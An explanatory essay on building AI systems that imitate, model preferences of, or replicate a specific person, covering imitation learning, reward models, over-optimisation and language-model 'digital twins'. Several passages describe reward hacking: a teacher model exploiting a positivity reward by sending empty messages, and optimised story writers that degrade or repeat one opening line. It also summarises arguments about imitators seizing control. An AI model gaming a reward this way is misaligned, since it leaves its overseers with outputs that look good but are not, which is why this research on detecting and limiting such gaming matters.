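The storm gates show how this could happen. Suppose opening them somehow earns a high reward, and the penalty allows a total divergence of 10 nats. The penalty measures divergence from the imitator, which mistakenly gave the act a probability of 1%, so making it certain adds ln(100) ≈ 4.6 nats, which is within the limit. The divergence from Ruth herself would be ln(1,000,000) ≈ 13.8 nats, so a penalty based on her would have prevented the act.

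The paper's main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable hypothesis. After an unprecedented event, a policy can earn nearly the maximum reward while staying close to this imitator. How far the policy must diverge depends mainly on the length of the program needed to describe the event and the reward. More data helps extremely slowly, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. Developers of self-driving cars have the same problem with new road conditions.

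Nobody can build the ideal imitator, so Cohen and colleagues tested part of the idea on Mixtral, an openly available language model. One copy played a student and another played a teacher. The researchers rewarded the teacher when the student's replies sounded positive. With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student then sent empty replies, which earned a safe, neutral score. Another language model compared transcripts and chose the original teacher over the trained one 89% of the time.

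A budget of 10 nats gave a milder version of the same behaviour. That budget roughly allows the teacher to do something the predictor would do once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would repeatedly answer "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. The predictor had apparently overestimated how often people do this, and the training exploited the error. They acknowledge that the experiment supports parts of the argument but does not confirm the theorem.

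They propose measuring the penalty against the imitator that asks when unsure. As long as the true policy is among its leading hypotheses, that imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would, so staying close to the imitator also means staying close to the person. But nobody knows how to compute a good approximation of this imitator for a large model. Ruth's system would be safer if it only imitated her and wasn't also rewarded for, say, the income from her land.

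### The alien actress

Even an imitator that never receives a reward might think nothing like Ruth. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky argues that predicting someone can take more intelligence than being her. Ruth could make up a four-digit code for her gate without effort, but anyone trying to predict the code would need to know a great deal about her. One of his own examples is a web page that gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. Its writer could start with the primes and multiply them, but a model reading from left to right has to factor the product to predict the primes. Similarly, an actress playing a clumsy person has to work out which mistakes that person would make, without becoming clumsy herself.

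The "alien actress" argument, which Wyeth discusses in *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, is that training might favour a cleverer mind that reasons about Ruth from the outside over one that simulates her. Running a simulation of Ruth once gives one thing she might do, but the log loss requires a probability. An imitator that relied on simulations alone would have to run her millions of times to find out that she does something once in a million decisions. The cleverer mind could match her on every recorded decision without caring about anything she cared about, and nobody could be sure what it would do in a new situation.

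Several of Yudkowsky's readers accepted that the training rewards improvement beyond human ability, which he confirmed was his point. One objected that the title claims much more, since a network could still learn to predict people by imitating how they think. Another pointed out that predicting text well enough to pass for a typical human is easier than predicting it almost perfectly. How far a real network goes beyond passing for a typical human depends on its size, design and data.

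Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reply to six arguments that an advanced imitator could cause human extinction. They start by observing that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would let everyone die if they did. An imitator that took control and let everyone die would therefore be a terrible imitation, and training pushes it away from this behaviour.

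One argument Cohen and Hutter reject is that an imitator must contain a planner, since people plan, and that this planner would seize power to achieve its ends. They answer that imitating people requires only the somewhat lazy planning that people do. The planner also needs to be given a goal and a list of available actions. If it works out which emails Ruth would send to buy a tractor, some other part of the system still has to send them.

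They also respond to Christiano's worry that the shortest program that generates a record might be a simulation run by schemers in another universe. The schemers would have to guess which world and which record to copy. A program that picks a world and a record in the same way, but without the schemers, would be shorter, so a good predictor should give it more weight.

These replies make extinction look less likely, but they depend on the imitator already being very good. Wyeth suspects that large neural networks trained to imitate are not safe by default. Even an imitator that is harmless to humanity could be wrong about Ruth's orchard.

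### Making a person easier to predict

Wyeth accepts the actress argument but thinks a solution follows from it. If an imitator could see everything that determines Ruth's next action, it could predict that action with a single simulation, which would be no harder than being her. He therefore proposes training the imitator on recordings of a person's brain as well as her behaviour.

At first, the recordings would run until almost the moment Ruth acts, so the network could infer her choice almost directly from them. Engineers would then gradually increase the delay. With a one-second delay, the network would have to work out a second of Ruth's thinking itself, and the delay might later grow to a minute. With luck, the network would learn to continue her thoughts instead of reasoning about her from the outside. Wyeth also insists on starting with an untrained network rather than a large language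 model, so that if the method fails, the result is unlikely to be much cleverer than the person.

Such a network could be useful even before it can run for long. Wyeth suggests running it for only twenty seconds at a time to warn a person when she is about to take a reasoning step she will soon regret.

The plan gets harder as the delay grows. Brain activity can be chaotic, so a recording from a minute ago determines much less than one from a moment ago. Simulating Ruth and predicting her would gradually become different tasks again. If her next sentence also depends on what a neighbour is about to say, the network has to predict the neighbour too, and may again need to be cleverer than Ruth. Wyeth regards this outside influence as the biggest obstacle and thinks the training would need a very carefully controlled environment.

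One commenter doubted that engineers would soon solve the remaining problem of making the network behave like the person in new situations, since years of research on distribution shift have brought little theoretical progress. Wyeth was more hopeful about recent theory. Another commenter suggested having an AI model the whole world and then extracting its model of the person. That would make it easier to keep up with changes in the person and to ask what she would think about events she never saw. But someone would have to find the person inside the AI's model, which Wyeth considers harder than imitation.

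*WBE and DRL*, by the independent technology writer Gwern Branwen, describes a middle way between copying a whole brain and training a network from scratch, in which brain recordings serve as additional training data. Branwen credits the idea to a Reddit commenter called starspawn0. Electrical recordings from listeners can supplement a piece of music, and brain scans can help train a network to organise itself more like a brain. Records of where drivers look can also teach a network which parts of a road matter.

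In one version, researchers would show the same pictures to many people while recording their brains. They would adjust a shared network to match one person's recordings slightly better, then repeat this with another person's. The network should gradually learn what human brains have in common. Gwern lists about two dozen related studies from 2014 to 2019 and is surprised that they worked at all. He says that a simpler method with more ordinary data would usually have done better.

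The result would resemble people in general, not Ruth. *Modular Brain AUNNs for Uploads*, also by Gwern, adds a second stage. Engineers would first train a "foundation brain model" on as many people and kinds of data as possible. They would then adapt it to one person using brain scans, personality tests, IQ and other measurements, scanning only the regions that best distinguish her from other people. As the general model improved, each new person would need less scanning. Image generators have similarly come to need fewer examples, and a good one can now learn a new subject from a handful of pictures.

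The existing data don't suit the first stage well. Researchers may have recordings of single neurons from one mouse, electrical activity from a second and a wiring map from a third, and they have almost no data on some brain regions. Gwern proposes a separate module for each region. Each module would learn to reproduce the data from its own region, and the modules together would have to reproduce measurements of the whole brain. He admits to "furiously handwaving" about how to train the connections between them.

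Even small-scale recordings can help, as they did in Rouse and colleagues' monkey experiments, but the choices in those experiments were only seconds away. Ruth left no brain recordings, so a general brain model would have to rely on her behaviour and on her preserved tissue, if there was any.

### How much data a lifetime provides

A rough calculation shows how much behaviour could reveal. A fast typist produces about ten characters a second, and each character of ordinary English carries about one bit of new information, because the text before it makes most letters easy to guess. If we allow 10 bits a second for everything a person deliberately does, 16 hours a day for 80 years, the total is

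10 × 3,600 × 16 × 365 × 80 ≈ 1.7 × 10¹⁰ bits

or about 2 gigabytes.

A brain stores far more information than a lifetime of behaviour provides. The largest mapped piece of mouse cortex has about 4,400 synapses per neuron. At that rate, a human brain with 86 billion neurons would have about 4 × 10¹⁴ synapses, so a range of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ is reasonable. If a synapse can have 26 distinguishable strengths, it stores log₂(26) ≈ 4.7 bits. All the synapses would then hold about 5 × 10¹⁴ to 5 × 10¹⁵ bits, at least 28,000 times as much as the behaviour.

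Both estimates are uncertain. Facial expressions and tone of voice might add a lot to the information in behaviour, and human neurons differ from the mouse neurons behind the synapse estimate. That estimate also leaves out the wiring, although identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes about 36 bits. Even if behaviour carried 100 times as much information as we allowed, it would still fall short by a factor of about 280, so nobody could work out the strengths of Ruth's synapses from her behaviour alone.

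Her values may need far fewer bits. Many synapses store abilities that have little to do with her values, such as balancing on a ladder or recognising faces. Others store things that nearly everyone in her society knows, which a model could learn from other people. Gwern suggests that the differences between people may consist of a few million letters of DNA and "a few megabytes of personal history". A few megabytes is tens of millions of bits, less than 1% of the estimate for lifetime behaviour. He gives no calculation, so the figure is only a suggestion of how small the personal part might be.

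Wyeth thinks values may be about as complex as the mind that holds them, so that working them out exactly would mean running the mind. His main reason is that people have preferences about themselves and those close to them. That could add a great deal of detail, whereas a thousand yes-or-no answers contain at most 1,000 bits. But not all of that detail would affect any one decision.

The quantity of data is therefore less of a problem than its relevance. If Ruth left a million words of letters, they would contain about 6 million bits, but most of those might be about the weather. One clear sentence about what should happen to the orchard after her death would help her system more than ten years of records of gate openings.

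### Whether a good predictor must become an emulation

An imitator that kept improving might eventually contain a working copy of the person. Wyeth calls his version of this idea upload necessity. The weak form is that building an agent that is smarter than a typical person and aligned with her is very hard in practice unless the agent is built around an emulation of her, whether or not its designers intended one. The strong form is that perfect alignment is impossible without an emulation. Wyeth finds this plausible but knows of no airtight mathematical argument for or against it.

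His example is an AI that learns a person's goals by working with her. It can ignore details such as how she bends her wrist when she flosses, but each new kind of task raises new questions about what she would want, so its model of her has to keep growing. He expects that in a successful system, the model would eventually become a full emulation of her.

A predictor can't just memorise Ruth's answers. If her decision could depend on 100 yes-or-no facts about a situation, there would be 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible situations. So the predictor has to calculate her answer from some of the considerations that would have influenced her.

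A predictor trained on Ruth's behaviour doesn't have to calculate the answer the way her brain did. In Sandberg and Bostrom's terms, it could simulate her without emulating her. Most of what happens in Ruth's brain at any moment makes no difference to what she thinks about a field. The data estimate also counts against such a predictor turning into a copy of her particular brain. It could succeed only by using some other method, or by filling in nearly everything from what human brains have in common.

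Wyeth considers several apparent counterexamples. Altruists serve other people without emulating them, but usually care about them less than those people care about themselves. Parents agree with their children partly because they shaped the children's values. Close friends, he says, are aligned to the extent that they simulate each other in detail. This last example seems to count against him, because Ruth's oldest friend could predict many of her decisions and act on them faithfully using a model of her that was nothing like an emulation.

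One reader objected that any powerful system that deals with people will model them accurately, whether or not it is on their side. A con artist, for example, may understand his victim very well. Wyeth replied that the important question is whether the system uses the model to make its decisions. Another reader thought the issue might depend on moral philosophy. If there are facts about how to turn someone's vague wishes into definite preferences, an AI could apply them without running an emulation of the person, and the emulation might do worse because it lacked the patience or ability to find them.

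Predicting a person probably doesn't require an upload when the task is limited. A predictor needs only a few facts about Ruth to tell whether she would lend her pump. The need for an upload becomes more plausible as the questions get broader. To predict what she would conclude after centuries of reflection, a model might need every memory that could start her on a new line of thought, and it would then be hard to distinguish from an emulation. The county's question is much more like the question about the pump, unless her answer would have depended on something that left no trace in her record.

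If a predictor did become that detailed, its owners could no longer treat it as just a model of Ruth. They might owe it the same treatment as an emulation made from a scan, even though nobody meant to create one.

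## Preference models trained on choices and ratings

A preference model scores options, so Ruth's AI system could use one to judge plans she never thought of, whereas an imitator of her can only suggest what she would have done. AI companies, which usually call these reward models, train them on people's choices between pairs of outputs, then train chatbots to produce outputs that score well.

### From choices to scores

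Suppose that while Ruth was well, her system had shown her pairs of plans for her land and asked her to pick one of each. A language model with an extra output layer reads each plan and gives it a score, r. The Bradley–Terry rule, which two statisticians published in 1952, turns a pair of scores into the probability that she picks plan A:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference. Equal scores give 50%. If Ruth picks A 75% of the time, the odds are 3 to 1, and the scores must differ by

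r_A − r_B = ln(0.75 / 0.25) = ln 3 ≈ 1.1

As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, developers fit the scores by maximum likelihood, which means minimising the same log loss as in imitation learning. If A scores 1.1 higher than B, the loss is 0.29 nats when Ruth picks A and 1.39 nats when she picks B. This gap gives the lowest average loss if she picks A three times out of four.

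The no-free-lunch result showed that nobody can infer what people want from their choices without assuming how the two are related, and the Bradley–Terry rule is one such assumption. It treats Ruth's inconsistencies as random errors that become rarer as the gap between two options' scores widens. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists further assumptions that often fail in practice, including that a single number captures a preference and that it doesn't matter who is choosing. The score gaps must also add up, so if Ruth picks A over B 75% of the time and B over C 75% of the time, the rule predicts that she will pick A over C 90% of the time. If she usually picks C over A, no set of scores can fit all three results.

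### Pooling many people

One person rarely makes enough choices to train a model from scratch, so developers combine choices from many people. Suppose the county asks 100 villagers whether to flood some fields or build a wall. Eighty of them would save a little tax if the fields were flooded, which is worth 1 point to each. The other twenty farm those fields and would lose 10 points each. The average effect of flooding is

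0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−10) = −1.2 points

but 80% of the villagers choose it, so a preference model scores it ln 4 ≈ 1.4 higher than the wall. The farmers could lose 1,000 points each and the scores would stay the same, because the data contain only which option each person chose. The model would also be the same if all 100 villagers had identical interests and each chose flooding 80% of the time.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but isn't part of the model's input, such as whether a villager farms. They proved that when there is hidden context, pooled training ranks options by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of beating another. The proof assumes that data is unlimited and that every pair of options is equally likely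 to come up.

The option with the highest Borda count may not be the majority's first choice. Suppose three villagers rank a wall first, ponds second and flooding third, while two rank ponds first, flooding second and the wall third. The wall beats each alternative 60% of the time, so its Borda count is 0.6. Ponds beat the wall 40% of the time and flooding every time, so their count is 0.7 and they win. If the three who prefer the wall pretend to rank ponds last, the ponds' count falls to 0.4 and the wall wins. People who know how the training works can therefore have a reason to misreport their preferences.

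Ratings would record how strongly people feel. A model fitted to ratings by ordinary least squares learns each option's average rating, so twenty very low marks could outweigh eighty slightly high ones. But this works only if everyone uses the scale the same way, and anyone could exaggerate their ratings. Siththaranjan and colleagues also note that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, so giving less weight to extreme feelings can be an advantage.

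Pooled comparisons rank options by average benefit if hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every option. But Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover that ranking from comparisons alone, however many there are.

The problem can arise even with one person's data. If Ruth made half her choices before her husband died and half afterwards, and the model doesn't know which were which, it combines her earlier and later preferences as if they came from two voters.

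Siththaranjan and colleagues' own remedy is to give each option a range of possible scores instead of one. They tested this on a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which some people had chosen the more helpful reply and others the more harmless one. An ordinary model trained on all the choices scored the harmful reply higher for 25% of a set of "jailbreaks", prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. When they used a model with ranges and judged each reply by the bottom of its range, this fell to 13%. That model picked the more helpful reply to ordinary prompts 66% of the time, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

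The county could treat a wide range as a sign that people in the village disagreed about flooding, but not as a reliable measure of how much the farmers would lose.

### A model for each person

Other researchers deal with hidden context by telling the model whose choices it is looking at. One approach learns a set of features from everyone's choices and gives each person their own list of weights, or vector:

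r_Ruth(plan) = w₁φ₁(plan) + w₂φ₂(plan) + …

Suppose φ₁ measures how well a plan protects the neighbours and φ₂ counts the old trees it saves. Plan A has values of 3 and 0, and plan B has 1 and 2. If Ruth's weights are 1 and 2, A scores 3 and B scores 5, so she should pick B about 88% of the time. A neighbour with the weights reversed should pick A about 88% of the time. In a real model, the features are learned in training and may not correspond to anything people have a name for.

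Learning a person's weights on a few shared features takes much less data than learning a whole model for them. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) reports adapting a model to a new person with a few dozen of their comparisons. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) uses uncertainty about a person's weights to choose which pair of responses to show them next. But if none of the shared features reflects why something matters to a person, no choice of weights can capture that preference.

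An adapter adjusts some of the network's own parameters for each person, so it can capture more, but it takes more computing. A simpler option is to put the person's past choices in the prompt and have the language model infer what those choices have in common.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, found a serious problem with the prompt method. They swapped the labels on a person's past choices, so that every option the person had chosen appeared as rejected. A model that had learned the person's tastes should have reversed its predictions, but 86% of the originally correct predictions stayed the same. The models were much more accurate in training when they had the past examples, so they did use them, but they may have relied on clues such as which topics the person had asked about.

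Wang and colleagues' alternative stores each past choice directly in a small set of parameters, W:

W_new = W + η v(k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ

Here k⁺ and k⁻ are the network's internal representations of the chosen and rejected options, v is a direction linked to higher scores, and η sets the step size. Swapping the labels reverses each adjustment exactly. With this method, 78% of the correct predictions changed in the same test.

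Personalisation helps less with real people than with simulated ones. The table gives the share of choices that models predicted correctly, where random guessing would get 50%. The results for real people come from *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), whose model writes a description of the person and a set of criteria before scoring each option.

| Benchmark | Users | Pooled model | Best personalised model | Source |
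|---|---|---|---|---|
| UF-P-2 | Constructed | 49.9% | 75.4% | Wang and colleagues |
| UF-P-4 | Constructed | 58.4% | 64.0% | Wang and colleagues |
| PersonalLLM | Simulated | 48.8% | 61.3% | Wang and colleagues |
| PRISM | Real | 63.3% | 65.3% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Chatbot Arena | Real | 67.2% | 72.7% | Zhang and colleagues |

The two groups used models of very different sizes, so only the gains within each row are comparable. The artificial users were designed to differ, so a pooled model can learn little from them. Real people agree about many things, and a pooled model therefore already predicts a good share of their choices.

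Zhang and colleagues raised their results to 68.1% on PRISM and 75.9% on Chatbot Arena by scoring each option many times and adding scores based on similar users. Scores based on similar users alone reached only 57.7% on PRISM. If that holds for choices about land as well as chatbots, the opinions of Ruth's like-minded neighbours can't replace her own choices. Three older personalised methods did worse than the pooled model on both benchmarks, though the pooled model had the advantage of more training data.

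Many people leave too little data for these methods. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025), which supplied both sets of real users, could build a personal description for only 59% of the training examples from PRISM and 18% of those from Chatbot Arena.

High scores on such tests don't always reflect knowledge of the individual. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) had a language model write one answer that met a user's particular needs and another that deliberately ignored them. Human annotators checked that both were good answers in general. The best model picked the answer that met the user's needs 76% of the time in its best category without any information about the user, probably because some personal needs overlap with what most people want.

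### Optimising against a learned score

Besides predicting Ruth's choices, her system would search for plans that score well. Every score contains some error, and a search tends to find plans whose scores are too high. Suppose the true values of plans and the errors in their scores each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the highest-scoring of 100 plans will have a score of about 3.5 but a true value of only about 1.8, while a perfect judge would have found a plan worth about 2.5.

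In this example, the true value still rises slowly as the system searches through more plans. It can start to fall if the search reaches plans for which the errors are much larger, such as plans unlike any in the training comparisons.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this effect in 2022. They used a fixed "gold" model in place of people and trained other preference models to predict its choices. As they optimised a system harder against a trained model, its gold score at first rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting system, then levelled off or fell. According to *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), larger preference models gave higher gold scores, while the optimised system's size made little difference across the two sizes tested.

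Gao and his colleagues didn't find a clear rule for how the amount of data matters. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one for a simplified case in which options have independent, normally distributed values:

gain ≤ σ √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is how much the options' true values vary, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of options relevant to a given question. The smaller of the two terms in the brackets sets the limit. With few comparisons, increasing K soon stops helping and risks over-optimisation.

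The benefit of more data grows very slowly. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises √(ln M) by about 40%. Aouad and colleagues tested this range with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, and the best achievable gold score closely followed the predicted curve. For their smallest preference model, a plain logarithm fitted almost equally well, so the exact shape is uncertain. They haven't yet tested the rule with human choices.

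If Ruth had made 50 comparisons and every option in them were relevant, the data term would be ln(101) ≈ 4.6. Picking the best of about 270 plans would use up that much divergence. These figures are rough because the formula treats options as unrelated, while a real model could also use data from other people.

A more accurate preference model isn't necessarily safer to optimise against. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to judge stories, then used these judges to train other models to write stories. Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on a fixed test at every model size. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, judges that answered immediately produced better story-writing models, according to a larger reference model. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning itself may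 not be the cause.

Over-optimisation was sometimes severe. One writer trained by a reasoning judge reached an Elo rating of 803 and then fell to 501. Elo, a rating system from chess, is a version of the Bradley–Terry rule. On the usual Elo scale, this gap means the reference model would prefer the writer at its best to the later version about 85% of the time.

Writers could also lose variety and still get high ratings. One highly rated writer opened 94% of its stories with the same line. Larger judges generally helped, but the reference model was itself a preference model trained on Reddit votes. When Raychev and colleagues asked a different model to compare the two kinds of writer, it chose those trained by the immediate judges in 42 of 80 cases, which is too close to half to confirm the result.

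The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) finds over-optimisation across training methods and model sizes. Retraining on fresh human feedback slows it, but each round helps less than the last. Ruth can't give fresh feedback, so her system would do better to choose among a few ordinary plans than to search through thousands for the highest score.

### What the scores leave out

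*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that only the differences between scores are meaningful. Adding 100 to every plan's score would leave all the predicted choices unchanged. The system might therefore learn that Ruth would rather lease the lower field than sell it, but not whether she could accept either. Including "leave it as it is" among the options would help, but only if someone had thought to offer it while she could still answer.

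A choice doesn't record the reason for it either, so a model trained on Ruth's refusals to sell the orchard would not learn whether she valued the trees for her husband's sake or for their fruit. More comparisons could distinguish the two reasons if somebody thought to test them. An interviewer could ask her, and some replicas use interviews for this purpose.

The training also doesn't distinguish a considered choice from a hasty one. Researchers could show people the same pairs again after giving them more information and a few days to think, then train on their later answers. That would capture a little reflection, but only on the questions the researchers asked. The model would still have no way to predict how Ruth's view would change when she saw the new flood maps.

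A preference model also scores questions unlike any that its raters saw, and an ordinary score does not show when the model is extrapolating. If none of Ruth's comparisons resembled the county's question, the score would depend mostly on features learned from other people, few of whom risked losing an orchard.

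## Language-model replicas of particular people

A language-model replica, which researchers also call a digital twin, can use Ruth Kessler's words to answer a question nobody asked her. If Ruth's AI system already had suitable data, it could send the county a replica's answer within minutes, but finding out whether the answer is right would be much harder.

### Putting a person into a prompt

The simplest way to build a replica is to paste everything available about the person into a prompt, add the new question and tell the model to answer as that person would. This leaves the model's parameters unchanged. The alternative is fine-tuning, which adjusts the parameters using examples of how people with known histories answered.

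The data can be almost anything the person has said or written. *InterviewSim* (2026) lists social media posts and interviews among the sources that researchers have used, and builds its own replicas from interviews that were already public. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) suggests using the repeat surveys and loyalty-programme records that companies already hold. Existing records are cheap, but nobody collected them to answer the questions the replica will be asked. Ruth's letters and diaries would have the same weakness.

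*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) compared several kinds of data from the same people. In the summer of 2024, an AI interviewer spoke with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. It asked up to 99 scripted questions, beginning with the story of the person's life, and added about 80 follow-up questions of its own. Participants spoke an average of about 6,500 words each.

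The participants then answered the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running questionnaire about Americans' lives and opinions, and took a personality test. They also played five economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. The first replicas used OpenAI's GPT-4o, but they were rebuilt with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 for a 2026 revision of the paper.

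The table shows how often the newer replicas gave exactly the same answer as the person on 150 GSS questions. The costs are for running the model at list prices and leave out the $60 each participant received for the interview and first round of questionnaires.

| Source of the answer | Answers matched | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer among participants | 59.3% | n/a |
| Replica from a paragraph of self-description | 59.7% | 0.13 cents |
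| Replica from basic demographic facts | 60.4% | 0.13 cents |
| Replica from survey answers | 69.3% | 1.24 cents |
| Replica from the interview | 69.4% | 0.29 cents |
| Replica from interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.78 cents |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 11.6 cents |

The survey replicas cost more to run than the interview replicas, partly because the researchers had to remove each question from the prompt before asking it. Someone asking a new question would avoid this expense. The interviews gave better results on work, background and religion, and the survey answers on most attitudes, which explains why combining them helped.

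An interview much shorter than two hours may be enough. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. The remaining fifth still covered many topics, so a 24-minute interview about one topic might do worse. Replacing the transcript with a bullet-point summary gave 68.7%, so accuracy depended far more on the content of people's answers than on their wording.

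A replica can find some answers in the transcript and infer others, such as that a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. The interviews contained the answers to about one in ten of the GSS questions and gave some basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. The researchers had already removed 27 questions that nearly repeated the interview. With those included, the interview replicas would have scored 72.4%.

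Park and colleagues got still better results by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-27B, an openly available model, on other participants' interviews and answers. Its accuracy rose from 69.0% to 75.2%. The same training with only demographic facts about each person reached 62.2%, so most of the benefit depended on having detailed personal data. But the training included other people's answers to the test questions, so to use this method for Ruth, the county would need hundreds of people who had given interviews and then faced a choice like hers.

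### The retest ceiling

It would be unfair to expect a replica to match a person more closely than she matches herself. Park and colleagues therefore divide a replica's accuracy by the person's own consistency over two weeks. For the replicas with both interview and survey data, the averages give

72.8% / 79.5% ≈ 92%.

This sounds close to perfect, but the most common answer does surprisingly well by the same measure:

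59.3% / 79.5% ≈ 75%.

Someone could get that score by giving every participant the same list of 150 answers, without knowing anything about any of them. A better measure of what the personal data add is how far they move the score from this baseline towards the ceiling:

(72.8 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3) ≈ 67%.

By this measure the interview alone gets halfway, and demographic facts cover only about 5% of the distance.

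The retest figure isn't a strict limit either. Suppose every question has two options, and Ruth gives her usual answer 88.5% of the time. Her answers on two occasions will agree when both are usual or both are unusual, which happens

0.885² + 0.115² ≈ 79.6%

of the time. A predictor that always gave her usual answer would be right 88.5% of the time, so its ratio would be 111%. Even a ratio of 100% could therefore leave a good deal to learn about her. On the other hand, people may remember what they said two weeks earlier, which makes the retest a demanding standard. On 108 of 131 comparable questions, participants were more consistent than an earlier study's estimates of those questions' reliability would suggest.

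A high ratio also doesn't mean that a replica can tell people apart. One GSS question asks whether a police officer may hit someone for using abusive language. The earlier GPT-4o replicas matched 94% of participants' answers, about as often as participants repeated their own answers, but the correlation between the replicas' answers and the participants' was −0.01. Nearly everybody gave the same answer, so the replicas could score well without identifying anyone who answered differently.

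Two sets of replicas can have the same average error but differ in whether they rank people correctly. Suppose two villagers rate their worry about flooding as 2 and 4 out of 7. Replicas that answer 3 for both are each wrong by one point and miss the difference between the villagers. Replicas that answer 3 and 5 are also each wrong by one point, but they put the villagers in the right order. The second pair would be more useful to a researcher who wants to know which villager worries more, but no more useful to a system that has to act on one villager's exact answer.

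Correlations also depend on whether they are calculated within each person or across people. On the personality test, the interview replicas' five trait scores correlated with the person's own at 0.83 on average. This correlation can be raised by knowing which traits tend to be high in most people. When Park and colleagues instead took one trait at a time and compared different people, the correlation was 0.56. In the economic games, the same change reduced it from 0.48 to 0.11. When the participants themselves repeated the tasks, their first and second results correlated across people at 0.86 for the personality test and 0.44 for the games.

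Ruth's system should predict her answers better than the average respondent's answers do, because the county could find out what most people would say by running a poll. A replica is worth having only if it is right about Ruth when she differs from most people, and she may well be unusual, since she turned down two good offers for an orchard.

### Nineteen studies with new questions

Park co-founded Simile, which develops simulations of people, after the study's initial analyses, and several of his co-authors also have stakes in such companies. Tests by other groups are therefore especially useful. The largest uses a public dataset introduced in *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, 2025). It contains 2,058 Americans' answers to about 500 questions on personality, reasoning, money and other subjects. Each person spent an average of 2.4 hours answering them over four rounds.

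In early tests, replicas reached 72% accuracy on answers left out of their prompts, which was 88% of the participants' consistency with their own answers. But the first test did not compare them with replicas given only demographic facts, and it used well-known experiments that might have been described in the language model's training data.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, ran a harder test. Toubia was a co-author, so the group had little reason to want the replicas to fail. They invited people from the original sample to take part in 19 new studies, and 1,784 did at least one. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a news article or accept an algorithm's role in hiring. The researchers gave each replica its person's original answers and then asked it the same new questions.

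Their accuracy measure gives credit for near misses:

accuracy = 1 − |replica's answer − person's answer| / range of the scale.

If someone answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her replica answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 83%. The table compares different amounts of information about the person.

| Information about the person | Average accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| None, with answers chosen at random | 62.9% | 0.00 |
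| None, with answers from the language model | 73.4% | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 74.8% | 0.20 |

Giving the replicas hundreds of answers about a person made them only 0.2 percentage points more accurate than giving them demographic facts, a difference that could be due to chance. The answers did improve predictions of how people differ from one another, but the correlation was 0.20, which accounts for about 4% of the variation between people.

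These results look hard to reconcile with the 12-point gain on the GSS from detailed data. Part of the difference comes from the scoring, which gives cautious answers near the middle of a scale a lot of credit for near misses. Scoring can't explain all of it, because Park and colleagues also measured errors by distance on the personality test, and there detailed data reduced the average error from 0.65 to 0.47 points on a five-point scale.

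The main reason is probably how much the new questions differ from the data. A replica that has someone's answers to most of the GSS can infer a good deal about the rest, since views on abortion, for example, help predict views on divorce. Its answers on the GSS therefore tracked differences between people well, with an estimated correlation of 0.64 on questions with ordered answers, compared with 0.76 when people retook the survey themselves. The 19 studies covered new subjects. The economic games also required people to do something other than describe themselves, and detailed data did not improve accuracy on them.

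The questionnaires may also contain too little information for any method to do much better. Peng and colleagues trained an ordinary machine-learning program, based on decision trees, separately for each outcome. Unlike the replicas, it could learn from other participants' answers to the same new question. Even when it was trained on 650 people's answers, its predictions had a correlation below 0.29 with the remaining people's answers. The replicas' correlation matched that of a version trained on about 180 people, which is a real achievement for a method that needs no answers to the new question. In predicting one person's exact answer, the replicas only matched a version trained on about 75 people.

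The county's question is more like the questions in these new studies than those in the General Social Survey. Ruth's replica would answer it better if somebody had interviewed her about land, her husband and what she owed the village. A two-hour interview about her career and politics might add very little.

### Centaur

A replica usually starts from a language model trained to be a helpful assistant. A model that had already learned how people behave might be a better starting point. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a dataset of more than 10 million choices made by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments.

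Centaur is a model of people in general, but adding a particular person's data to its prompt can turn it into a replica of that person. When Peng and colleagues tried this with the *Twin-2K-500* participants, Centaur did worse than GPT-4.1. They suggest that Llama may be a weaker base model, or that their long questionnaires may have been too unlike the experiments Centaur was trained on. The result shows that training on millions of choices in laboratory tasks doesn't necessarily help a model predict a particular person's survey answers, but it doesn't rule out the approach.

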